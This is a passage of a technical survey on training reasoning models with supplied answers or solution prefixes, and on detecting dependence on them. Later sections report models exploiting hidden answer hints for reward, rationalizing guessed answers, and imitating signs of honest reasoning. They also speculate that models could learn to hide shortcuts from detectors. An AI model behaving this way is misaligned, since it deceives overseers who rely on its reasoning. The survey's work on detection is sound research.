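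*Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, the earlier version of the work submitted to ICLR 2026, gives a more concrete account. The model tends to restate the prefix in its own words before continuing. Because this restatement is part of its response, a correct final answer reinforces it. When the model later sees only the problem, it restates the problem and may then produce the ideas that the prefix had supplied. On this account, the model can learn the prefix's content even though leaving the prefix out of the loss prevents it from copying the wording.

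To test the stitching explanation, Qu and colleagues trained a model with an instruction not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to any part of the prefix. As they had predicted, it solved more problems with the prefix and fewer without it than the model trained with the normal instruction. On one inequality problem, the model trained with the normal instruction reused ideas from the prefix when it worked unaided, while the other model took a different, shallower approach. The test doesn't separate the effect of going back over early steps from the effect of restating the prefix, because the new instruction prevents both.

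### Too much help can block the transfer

The ICLR submission also compares three ways to choose the prefix. The preferred choice was the shortest prefix from which the model succeeded in at least 30% of 16 attempts. The alternatives were a random prefix and the first quarter of the solution for every problem.

The shortest workable prefix gave the best results overall. Random prefixes did about as well on the training problems and on AIME, but worse on new hard problems and on HMMT. Supplying the first quarter of every solution reduced the share of unsolved problems no faster than ordinary reinforcement learning with no help. The researchers conclude that overly informative help inhibits transfer. They suspect that a fixed quarter makes some problems much easier than others, and that training then concentrates on the easy ones.

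If that explanation is right, the cause would be uneven difficulty as well as the amount of help. A quarter of a solution can be too much help for one problem and too little for another. A cleaner test would lengthen each problem's prefix until all the problems had the same high success rate.

### Openings from the model's own rare successes

PrefixRL, a method from Setlur and colleagues, uses the model's own solutions, so it doesn't need human ones. The model attempts each problem from the question alone until it solves it, and the trainer cuts prefixes from that one correct chain. The researchers used 1,000 problems that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after fine-tuning on reasoning chains, had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. Finding correct chains therefore took a long search, but they had to do it only once.

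This removes the main worry about answer-conditioned chains. The model wrote each chain without seeing the answer, and the trainer kept it because its final answer was correct, so it is a sample from the true posterior described earlier. The chain may contain a mistake and still reach the right answer by luck, but the model couldn't have been rationalizing an answer it hadn't seen.

PrefixRL is also one of the few methods that use a literal prefill. The prefix is placed at the start of the model's turn, inside an open think block, and the model continues from there. Each problem appeared in training three times with a prefix and once without. Each prefix ended at a random point between 40% and 80% of the way through the reasoning chain.

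The main baseline fine-tuned the model on the same correct chains and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. With equal total compute, including the compute used for the search, PrefixRL ended about 45 percentage points higher with Llama and 30 points higher with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the training problems when the models solved them unaided. On AIME 2025, it beat the baseline by 12 points with Llama. These gains are much larger than POPE's, though the studies used different problems and baselines.

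Prefixes that cover 40% to 80% of a reasoning model's chain can be consistent with the finding that a quarter of a human solution is too much, because the two kinds of text differ. A human solution is short and has no detours, so its first quarter may contain the decisive idea. A model's chain can include thousands of tokens of false starts, and the decisive idea may come late. The model's success rate when it continues from the end of the prefix is therefore a better measure of help than the percentage of text supplied.

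Setlur and colleagues also trained models only on problems with prefixes, then tested them with prefixes of every length. When training included fairly short prefixes, accuracy rose first near the trained lengths, then for shorter prefixes, and eventually with no prefix, which they call back-generalization. When training used only very long prefixes, accuracy without a prefix improved much more slowly, with some improvement after 800 steps. When the long prefixes came from Qwen and the model in training was Llama, that improvement was still limited after 800 steps. These results are direct evidence that practice at finishing nearly complete solutions is a weak way to teach a model to start them.

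The model learned to do more than reproduce the prefix. On one problem, many of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in nearly 90% of its continuations. As training went on, it used that theorem less and turned to Dirichlet's theorem, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of its early responses. Its responses without a prefix changed in the same way. Setlur and colleagues argue that stitching can't fully explain this, because the model also changed how it began problems, even though it had never practised beginning them in this experiment.

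Another experiment replaced the prefix with a different problem and its full solution. After training on one problem alongside a related solved problem, the model solved the first problem in 63% of sets of four attempts. It also solved the related problem 60% of the time when given that problem alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the first problem reached only 18%, and training with an unrelated solved problem did no better. The experiment involved only three problems, but it included an unrelated-context control, which most work on supplied answers lacks.

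A proof also shows that prefixes don't change the goal of training. If every prefix comes from a correct solution that the model could in principle learn to write, a model that does best on the mixture of aided and unaided problems also does best on the unaided ones. This is because a model that can write the full solution unaided can also finish it from any prefix. The proof covers only a perfectly trained model, so it doesn't guarantee that a given amount of practice with prefixes will improve unaided work.

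### Correcting for the missing prefix

POPE and PrefixRL keep the prefix h in the context when they compute the update. They raise p(y | x, h), the probability of a good continuation y given the problem x and the prefix, and rely on the improvement carrying over to p(y | x), the probability given the problem alone. Leaving the prefix's tokens out of the loss doesn't change this, because the model still predicts the remaining tokens with the prefix in context.

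Agrawal and colleagues instead aim the update at the unaided problem. Let f(y) be any quantity the trainer wants to average over unaided responses, such as the reward. Multiplying and dividing by p(y | x, h) gives

Σ p(y | x) f(y) = Σ p(y | x, h) × [p(y | x) / p(y | x, h)] × f(y)

The left side is the average over responses written without the prefix, and the right side is an average over responses written with it, each weighted by the importance ratio in brackets. This ratio is the response's probability without the prefix divided by its probability with the prefix. The two sides are equal as long as every response the model could write without the prefix is also possible with it.

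In a simple example, each response has two tokens, a method followed by an answer. The problem is to find the larger root of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, which is 3, and the prefix contains a hint to factor. Without the hint, the model chooses "Factor" with probability 0.1 and then answers 3 with probability 0.5. With the hint, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.75. If it chooses "Guess", it always answers 4. The ratio of the probability of "Factor, 3" without the hint to its probability with the hint is (0.1/0.8) × (0.5/0.75), or about 0.083.

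| Response | Probability without hint | Probability with hint | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor, 3 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.083 |
| Factor, 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Guess, 4 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 |

The correct response gets only a twelfth of its usual weight, because the hint made it twelve times as likely. The guess gets much more weight, because the model usually guesses without the hint. In general, if the success rate is p without the hint and q with it, the average ratio is p/q for correct responses and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for wrong ones. The model therefore gets little credit for a success that depends heavily on the hint, and a larger penalty for failing despite it.

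With exact ratios, the update is the same on average as in unaided training, but less noisy. In the example, a correct response appears in 60% of samples with a small weight, instead of in 5% with full weight. On the hardest problems, which the model could never solve unaided, p is zero and correct responses get no weight. Agrawal and colleagues point out that wrong responses can still produce an update. But when every unaided response is wrong, these updates cancel on average, because the average of ∇ log p(y | x) over everything the model writes is zero.

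In practice, they give each token its own ratio instead of multiplying the ratios across the response. "Factor" then has a weight of 0.125 and "3" about 0.67, so the correct response gets more credit than it would under the exact calculation. They also clip some of the ratios, as GRPO normally does. These changes make training more stable, but the identity no longer holds exactly, and some of the measured benefit may come from these departures from the exact calculation.

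For their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 595 MATH problems that it had failed in all 64 attempts. The prompt included the smallest portion of the reference solution (20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of it) that gave at least one success in eight attempts. They also ran their own versions of POPE and PrefixRL on the same data. The table gives average single-attempt accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

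| Training | 7B model | 3B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 22.0 | 17.2 |
| GRPO | 27.8 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| PrefixRL | 28.4 | 23.4 | 16.4 |
| POPE | 30.3 | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| Off-Context GRPO | 31.7 | 25.2 | 19.4 |

The corrected method beat GRPO by 3.9 points with the 7B model, averaged over three training runs. About two thirds of that lead came from one of the three tests, Gaokao2023, where scores also varied most between runs. The method led POPE by 1.4 points with one attempt per problem, but it had no lead with 16 attempts. The figures for the smaller models come from single runs.

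Results on the training problems suggest that the correction withholds credit, as the formula predicts. After training, the 3B model solved 6.1% of these problems unaided with POPE but only 1.3% with Off-Context GRPO, compared with 1.0% for GRPO. Off-Context GRPO still did better on the separate tests, so the correction's benefit for that model can't come mainly from learning to solve the hard problems it practised on. With the 7B model, POPE and Off-Context GRPO were close, at 6.8% and 6.2%.

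PrefixRL fell below GRPO with both smaller models, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest that back-generalization depends on a model's capacity. The type of model could matter as much. These Qwen2.5 models are ordinary chat models that write fairly short solutions, whereas the original PrefixRL experiments used long reasoning chains. If skills carry over because a model revisits early steps, one that rarely does so should benefit less. The prefixes here also came from reference solutions rather than the model's own successful attempts.

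### Adjusting the prefix during training and then removing it

A prefix that gives a 50% success rate at the start of training becomes too long as the model improves. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) adjusts the length continually. The prefix is again a prefill, an assistant message that the model continues, and the loss excludes its tokens.

At regular intervals, the software measures the share of correct responses and moves a common prefix length toward the value that should make 50% of responses correct. Suppose the prefix covered 60% of each solution and the success rate was 70%, and that shortening the prefix to 55% lowered the success rate to 66%. If each cut of five percentage points lowers the success rate by about four points, reaching 50% success should require shortening the prefix by another 20 points. The method limits each change to five points, so the next prefix covers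 50% of each solution. Harder problems get a prefix up to 15 percentage points longer than the common length, and easier ones get a prefix up to 15 points shorter.

Over the last fifth of training, a falling upper limit on prefix length shortens the prefixes to zero. The success rate drops below the target, which weakens the training signal, but the model practices solving problems without a prefix, as it will have to after training. POPE and PrefixRL provide this practice by including problems without prefixes throughout training.

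Beliaev trained Qwen3 models on about 6,800 hard mathematics problems, using prefixes from reasoning chains written by DeepSeek-R1. With equal training compute, the method reached 2.1 times GRPO's accuracy on new problems of the same kind with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and 1.6 times with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Responses were also about half as long. Because the model has less to generate after a prefix, the 1.7-billion-parameter model went through the data about twice with this method and once with GRPO. The compute comparison excludes the initial measurements of difficulty, which took roughly 37,000 responses.

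Adjusting the prefix length during training doesn't always improve results. Agrawal and colleagues also tested a version that chose new prefixes as the 7B model improved, and it scored 30.8, compared with 31.7 for prefixes chosen once at the start. This doesn't directly conflict with Beliaev's result, because their adaptive method doesn't steer the whole batch toward a 50% success rate as Beliaev's does.

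### Starting from a wrong attempt at an easy problem

Models trained with GRPO also learn little from problems they nearly always solve. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) make such problems harder by starting the model's response with the opening of a wrong attempt. The trainer supplies no part of a correct solution, and the model has to notice the mistake and recover.

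The researchers found 2,147 MATH problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. For each problem, they took one of the model's rare wrong attempts, cut it off at nine different points, and kept the opening from which the model solved the problem closest to half the time. They trained only on these problems with the wrong openings supplied. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests, with no opening supplied.

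| Training problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.6 |
| The 2,147 easy problems, without prefixes | 40.7 |
| The 2,147 easy problems, with wrong openings | 44.5 |
| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0 |
| The easy problems with wrong openings, plus the less easy MATH problems | 42.3 |

Adding the wrong openings made nearly useless problems about as good for training as new problems of medium difficulty. The model sometimes writes such openings without help, so learning to recover from them also helps it solve problems unaided. This benefit is less certain when the opening comes from a human solution, because the model might never write it on its own.

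The exact success rate mattered little. Openings chosen for a 25% success rate led to a score of 44.2, and those chosen for 75% led to 43.9. Cutting every wrong attempt at its midpoint, without measuring success rates, led to 44.3. A trainer may not need to keep the success rate at exactly 50%, at least on problems like these.

The gain also shows that a prefix can help without containing anything correct, just by producing groups with both right and wrong responses. Correct prefixes may help partly for the same reason. Comparing correct and wrong prefixes that lead to equal success rates on the same problems would show how much the correct content adds.

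Models trained on wrong openings also recovered better from mistaken early steps than models trained in the usual way. But correct early steps helped them somewhat less, because they were more likely to abandon sound reasoning.

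## Testing whether a trained model relies on a supplied answer

Training on supplied answers can leave a model dependent on them in two ways. It may do well only when someone gives it an answer. If the trainer deleted the answers from the training text, the model may instead guess an answer and then write reasoning to justify it. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't reveal the guessing, because a lucky guess counts as a correct answer.

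### The test procedure

The tester needs problems that did not appear in training. It also helps to compare three models: the original, the one trained on answer-conditioned chains, and a copy trained on answer-blind chains for the same problems. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Give each model the problems with no answer and record its accuracy.
2. Repeat with the correct answer supplied, in the same place and wording as when the trainer generated the chains.
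3. Repeat with a plausible wrong answer in that place. Record how often the model still gets the problem right and how often it repeats the wrong answer.
4. Take the chains from step 1 for problems that all the models solved. Cut each chain off at several points, close the think block and make the model answer at once. Include a cut at 0%, which leaves no reasoning at all.
5. For each model, plot the share of correct answers against the share of the chain it had, and calculate the area under the curve. A larger area means the correct answer was available earlier.

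The numbers in the next table are invented, purely to show how to read the results.

| Invented results | Original model | After answer-blind training | After answer-conditioned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer: correct | 60% | 68% | 52% |
| Correct answer supplied: correct | 85% | 88% | 97% |
| Wrong answer supplied: correct | 50% | 58% | 15% |
| Wrong answer supplied: repeats it | 25% | 22% | 78% |
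| Forced answer after 0% of the chain | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After 25% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| After 50% | 45% | 40% | 70% |
| After 75% | 75% | 70% | 80% |
| After 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Area under the curve | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.66 |

The row with no answer matters most because people will use the model without a supplied answer. Answer-conditioned training lowered this score by 8 points, while answer-blind training raised it by 8. A tester who always supplied the correct answer would have ranked the answer-conditioned model first.

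Supplying a wrong answer tests how much the model relies on the answer it is given. The answer-conditioned model solved 52% of the problems unaided but only 15% when given a wrong answer. So on at least 37% of the problems, the wrong answer kept it from a solution it could otherwise reach. The original model also repeated the wrong answer a quarter of the time, so only the increase over that rate can be due to training.

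In the truncation rows, all three models start at 10%, so the problems are equally easy for them to guess. After a quarter of the chain, the answer-conditioned model is right three times as often as the others. It may have guessed early and spent the rest of the chain justifying the guess, or it may have solved the problem quickly and then checked its work. To tell which, someone has to read the first quarter of the chains and see whether it contains working that leads to the answer.

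### What happens when the help disappears or is wrong

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of the first three steps that used worked solutions instead of bare answers. The researchers trained one model with the full solution in every prompt. Their method, RGPO, supplied part of a solution only after the model had failed, kept the responses that then succeeded, and trained on them without the solution. The table shows accuracy on a mathematics benchmark. When a solution was supplied, it came after the question.

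| Solution supplied at test time | Trained with full solutions | RGPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.2 | 93.8 |
| None | 33.6 | 38.4 |
| Shuffled | 20.4 | 25.5 |

Compared with no solution, a shuffled solution lowered the fully hinted model's score by 13.2 points and the RGPO model's by 12.9. The RGPO model's higher score with shuffled solutions therefore mostly reflects its better unaided reasoning, rather than the greater resistance to bad help that they conclude RGPO gives it.

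The same paper includes a simulation that shows why the test problems must be new. The simulated model can either reason step by step or pick one of 100 possible answers directly. When it trained with the complete solution and answer in view, its accuracy without them was 1%, the same as guessing. In another version, the trainer removed the solution before each update on the successful responses, as trainers usually do with supplied answers. That model solved 71.2% of the hard training problems unaided but only 1% of new ones, because it had memorized the answers. The option to pick an answer directly is built into the simulation, so the result shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

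Real models can also learn to use an answer that nobody has pointed out. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (September 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train small models on hard mathematics problems, with the correct answer included in the prompt as the question's index number. These models reached a higher reward than models trained on clean prompts, but they failed when the researchers removed the number or replaced it with a misleading one. This is the case described earlier in which the answer stays in the context but does not count toward the loss.

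One of their examples shows what dependence can look like when the prompt contains no hint or answer options. The question was how many of 93 students take only mathematics, if 70 take mathematics, 54 take a language and everyone takes at least one. The model correctly derived 39 and repeated it several times. It then wrote that "typical problem constraints and options" suggested 28, and answered 28.

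Zhang, Liu and colleagues count a response as a shortcut if the model is right with the hint and wrong without it. Chance alone can produce this pattern when the model gets only one attempt per condition. A model that solves a problem half the time, with or without the hint, will be right with it and wrong without it in a quarter of cases. Several attempts per condition make the label more reliable.

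Some models can tell that they did not write the text in their own turn, which also complicates testing with a wrong prefill. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) prefilled responses with arguments against a model's usual preferences, such as its preference for indie games over blockbusters. When the prefill was in the model's thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 moved back toward its usual preference 48.6% of the time. When asked afterward, it identified 9% to 35% of the opposing prefills as text it had not written, depending on their position, with no false alarms.

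An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether models flagged the text, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual choice. These findings concern preferences, so models may respond differently to a wrong sum. Still, a model that ignores a wrong prefilled answer might be ignoring any text it didn't write. Prefilling the correct answer in the same wording can help test this. If the model discards that too, its rejection of the wrong answer is weak evidence of its mathematical ability.

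### Cutting the chain short

The truncation test dates from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers cut a large model's chains of thought after each sentence and asked for an answer, without supplying any answers in the prompt. The full chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. In a related test, they inserted a mistake into a chain and let the model continue, which ranked the tasks in nearly the same order. They warn that reasoning written after the conclusion is settled can still accurately describe how the model reached it.

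In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) introduced TRACE, which uses truncation to test whether individual responses rely on a supplied answer. They trained models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with the correct answer disguised as a problem ID in the prompt. TRACE cuts each chain of thought at several points, samples five answers at each, and computes the area under the curve of average reward across those points. It flags a response if its area exceeds the average for the model before training.

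The trained models' reasoning often looked normal. In one counting problem, the model wrote 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. The product is 96, but 48 was the correct answer to the problem and the number in the prompt.

Detection studies usually report an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that are shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that the detector flags, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on hidden mathematics answers, TRACE approached 1, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the chains of thought levelled off near 0.7. For programming, the prompt openly contained the solution and an instruction not to cheat. TRACE scored about 0.6, and a 32-billion-parameter model that read the chains of thought scored below 0.1.

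TRACE has to check whether each forced answer earns a reward, but ConfLens, a detector by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, works without an answer key. After each step of the chain, ConfLens closes the think block, opens an answer field and measures the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Low entropy means the model has settled on how its answer begins, whether or not that answer is correct. ConfLens converts the entropy into a confidence score and computes the area under the confidence curve. Shortcut responses tend to reach high confidence early, which the researchers call premature answer commitment.

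ConfLens may therefore be useful for a model that guesses first, since it can detect when the model has committed to a wrong guess. Measuring how often truncated chains give the correct answer would miss that. However, ConfLens examines only the first token of the answer, so it is less informative for long answers than for short ones.

The table compares the detectors on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained and tested with hidden answers in the prompt. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen shortcut response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

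| Detector | Mathematics AUROC | Mathematics F1 | Code AUROC | Code F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reading the chain | not given | 0.622 | not given | 0.384 |
| TRACE | 0.923 | 0.902 | 0.708 | 0.658 |
| ConfLens | 0.874 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.748 |

If half the responses were shortcuts, flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.67, so GPT-4o's scores are poor. TRACE had a higher AUROC than ConfLens on mathematics with all three models tested, but a lower one on code. ConfLens took less than a tenth as long as TRACE on this model. However, the researchers set both detectors' thresholds using labelled examples, which an auditor may not have. Shortcuts were also harder to detect early in training, when the model had only begun to use them.

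### Probes that can still read the answer

A truncation test can give a completely misleading result if the supplied answer stays in the context. *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as a mathematics tutor, without further training. The tutor explained 1,000 GSM8K problems with no answer key, with the correct key, and with a key that was one too high. The key was a private note in the prompt, and the tutor had instructions to write as if deriving the answer from the problem.

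The researchers made the model answer with no explanation, and again after cutting each explanation at five points from 10% to 100% of its length. They then repeated the test on the explanations written with the correct key, but removed the key from the prompt.

| Explanation written with | Key visible during the test? | Correct at 0% | Correct at 10% | Median area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No key | No key | 11.6% | 11.3% | 0.375 |
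| Correct key | Yes | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.900 |
| Correct key | No | 11.6% | 12.6% | 0.375 |

When the key was visible, the model was reading it, so the answer seemed to be available from the start of the explanation and the median area was the largest this test allows. Once the key was removed, the explanations written with it revealed the answer no earlier than those written without one. Among the 746 problems where both explanations ended correctly, the average difference in area was −0.009, which is indistinguishable from zero.

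The key still affected the tutor's answers. Accuracy was 78.2% with no key, 89.1% with the correct key and 61.3% with the wrong one. With the wrong key, 272 of the tutor's 387 incorrect answers matched the key. So a model can depend on a supplied answer even though its explanation reveals the answer no earlier than usual, and the truncation test alone, with the key removed, would not have detected this dependence.

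In the mathematics chains that Lee and colleagues studied, by contrast, the answer appeared early much more often when the model had seen it. The tutor's problems were easier, its explanations were only about 350 tokens long, and its instructions discouraged it from revealing the key. Any of these could account for the difference.

TRACE also leaves the hint in the prompt when it forces an answer. That is reasonable for its purpose, because models trained without hints see the same prompt and don't get the same high scores. But a high TRACE score shows only that the model can get the answer early from its whole context, including the hint. To test whether the reasoning itself reveals the answer, an auditor has to delete the supplied answer, including any prefill, before forcing answers from the truncated reasoning.

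### Other reasons for an early answer

Models also settle on an answer early when they find a question easy. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' internal activity long before a text reader could identify them in the chain of thought. This was especially true of the recall questions in MMLU, and less so of the harder questions in GPQA-Diamond. An early answer on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on a supplied answer, so the procedure compares models on the same problems.

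Wang, Joshi and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions let a model guess from the options. Models that reason for too long also get higher scores, because they reach the answer in a smaller fraction of the chain. The researchers suggest measuring this effect on problems with no hint. If the original model already exploits hints, its average score is too high to serve as a threshold. They also expect that penalizing high TRACE scores during training would teach models to hide shortcuts from the test, though they haven't tried it.

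Forcing an answer gives the model an unusual task. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) notes that asking for only the answer may change how a model processes the question. A correct answer can also become incorrect as the chain gets longer, since later text can introduce an error. Shen and colleagues found 80 explanations written with the key visible that gave the correct answer at 10% of their length but not at 100%.

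*Drop the Act* (2026) separates three properties that people often group as faithfulness: whether the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable, whether the written premises imply the answer, and whether the written steps caused the answer. Truncation measures only the first. The arithmetic error that led to 48 is a failure of logic, which a reader can find by multiplying the numbers.

### A model deliberately trained to reason after the fact

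A test for rationalization is hard to validate without a model known to rationalize. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) built such a model, which they call a model organism, in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*. They fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B-Think on three tasks, such as counting business days between dates, with 5,000 examples per task. The prompt stated the correct answer, and the model learned to write a chain of thought and then that answer. They trained a healthy comparison model on the same chains without the answer in the prompt.

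They tested the models with three measures. Necessity compares the probability of the model's answer after its chain, p₁, with the probability when an instruction tells it not to reason, p₂:

Necessity = (log p₁ − log p₂) / −(log p₁ + log p₂)

If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.01, Necessity is 0.96, so the model needed its chain. If the two probabilities are equal, Necessity is 0. Paraphrasability makes a similar comparison after another model rewords the chain, and Substantivity makes one after the researchers replace it with a chain from an unrelated task.

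The necessity measure detected the post-hoc model, whose score fell further below the healthy model's on all three tasks as training went on. The researchers had no firm prediction for the other two measures, which they designed to detect models that hide information in their wording or reason without writing it down.

However, when the researchers told the post-hoc model not to reason, they left the correct answer in its prompt, so almost any model could have given that answer without a chain of thought. The growing difference during training suggests that the model also learned something, but the experiment doesn't show whether it could still solve the problems without being given the answer. The obvious next step would be to repeat the test with the answer removed from the prompt.

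The formula can also mislead when a model is very confident. If p₁ is 0.999 and p₂ is 0.99, removing the chain hardly changes the probability, yet Necessity is 0.82. An auditor should look at the two probabilities as well as the score.

### Using answer-conditioned chains as examples to beat

A model can know an answer without anyone supplying it, because the problem may have appeared in its earlier training data. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for recalling the answer and making up an explanation. Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, propose a method called HIPPO that uses answer-conditioned chains to discourage this:

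1. The model attempts a problem unaided.
2. The same model writes eight more responses with the correct answer in the prompt.
3. If an unaided attempt is correct, a small judge model compares it with each of those eight responses, in both orders to cancel out any preference for the one it reads first.
4. The attempt earns a bonus of 0.25 if it wins more than half of the comparisons, in addition to 1 for a correct answer and 1 for the right format.

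This method uses such chains only as a standard that the model's reasoning has to exceed, whereas STaR trains the model to imitate them.

To test HIPPO, the researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mostly on final answers with no reasoning, so that it could give answers it couldn't derive. They then applied reinforcement learning to the same problems. They ran both steps separately for mathematics, using problems from DeepScaleR, and for medicine, using problems from MedQA.

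| Training | DeepScaleR | Average of five mathematics and general tests | MedQA | Average of six medical and biology tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 38.8 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.2 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| With HIPPO | 46.2 | 55.5 | 61.7 | 55.4 |

HIPPO's lead is small, and more than half of its lead in the medical average comes from one subset of genetics questions. When the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing bonus with the raw share of comparisons won, HIPPO scored 58.3 on MedQA, below ordinary reinforcement learning.

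The effect on reasoning quality may matter more. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered a stronger judge model's ratings of MedQA explanations from their level after fine-tuning, while HIPPO raised them. But HIPPO trains the model to score well with a judge that reads the text, so some of this improvement could be in how the reasoning looks.

Lin, Zhang and Feng also compared how easily the model predicted the reasoning followed by the answer with how easily it predicted the answer followed by the reasoning. On the problems used for training, the advantage of putting the reasoning first fell from 14.84 in the original model to 0.93 after ordinary reinforcement learning. They take this as a sign that the trained model often starts from the answer. The advantage also fell on MATH-500, their uncontaminated comparison, from 13.72 to 4.28, so memorized answers can't explain the whole change.

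### Reading the reasoning of a dependent model

People who oversee AI systems sometimes read a model's reasoning to find out why it gave an answer. If the model settled on the answer before reasoning, the reasoning may leave out the real cause. A medical example from Lin, Zhang and Feng shows how convincing such reasoning can be. The question described an infection with *Bordetella pertussis*, the bacterium that causes whooping cough, and asked which culture medium to use. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning chose the correct medium but named a different bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. It then attributed the whooping cough toxin's mechanism to *Pseudomonas* and claimed that the medium isolates *Pseudomonas*.

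Each step seems to support the next, so a reader would need to know the medicine to notice the problem.

Automated readers have the same difficulty. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested two leading reward models, which score responses for use in training. Among the mathematics responses the models accepted, the share that were correct was 9.4 percentage points higher than the share that were faithful. Training on such scores could reward rationalization. Adding a warning from ConfLens to suspicious responses made the reward models accept more faithful ones.

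Training data can even teach a model to imitate the signs of honest reasoning. *SkillFactory* prompted the model not to mention the supplied answer, to say that something did not feel right and "maybe I should try again", and then to reason toward that answer. A filter also removed every response containing the word "hint". A reader of these chains would see the model express doubt and change course, without seeing that the doubt and the change came from the supplied answer.

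Examining a model's internal activity may be a better test than reading its text. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied models that changed their answers to multiple-choice questions because of a hint in the prompt, without acknowledging the hint. They trained simple classifiers to detect this behavior from the models' internal activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, a classifier predicted the behavior as well as a language model that read the whole chain of reasoning. After the reasoning was complete, a classifier did better than the language model.

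Reading a model's chain of thought is most effective for detecting reliance on a hint when the model has to write out steps to use it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues disguised some answers as calculations, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. Their models took longer to learn to exploit these hints but eventually earned nearly full reward. Because the models had to write out the calculation, a large model reading their chains of thought could detect the exploitation much more easily than when the prompt stated the answer directly.

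When a model trained on chains with the answers deleted guesses an answer and justifies it, the prompt contains no hint and the chain contains no calculation that decodes one, so a reader has less to look for. The detectors above have mostly been tested on models that had a hint or a faulty reward to exploit. Apparently no one has tried them on a model trained with a deleted answer prefix.
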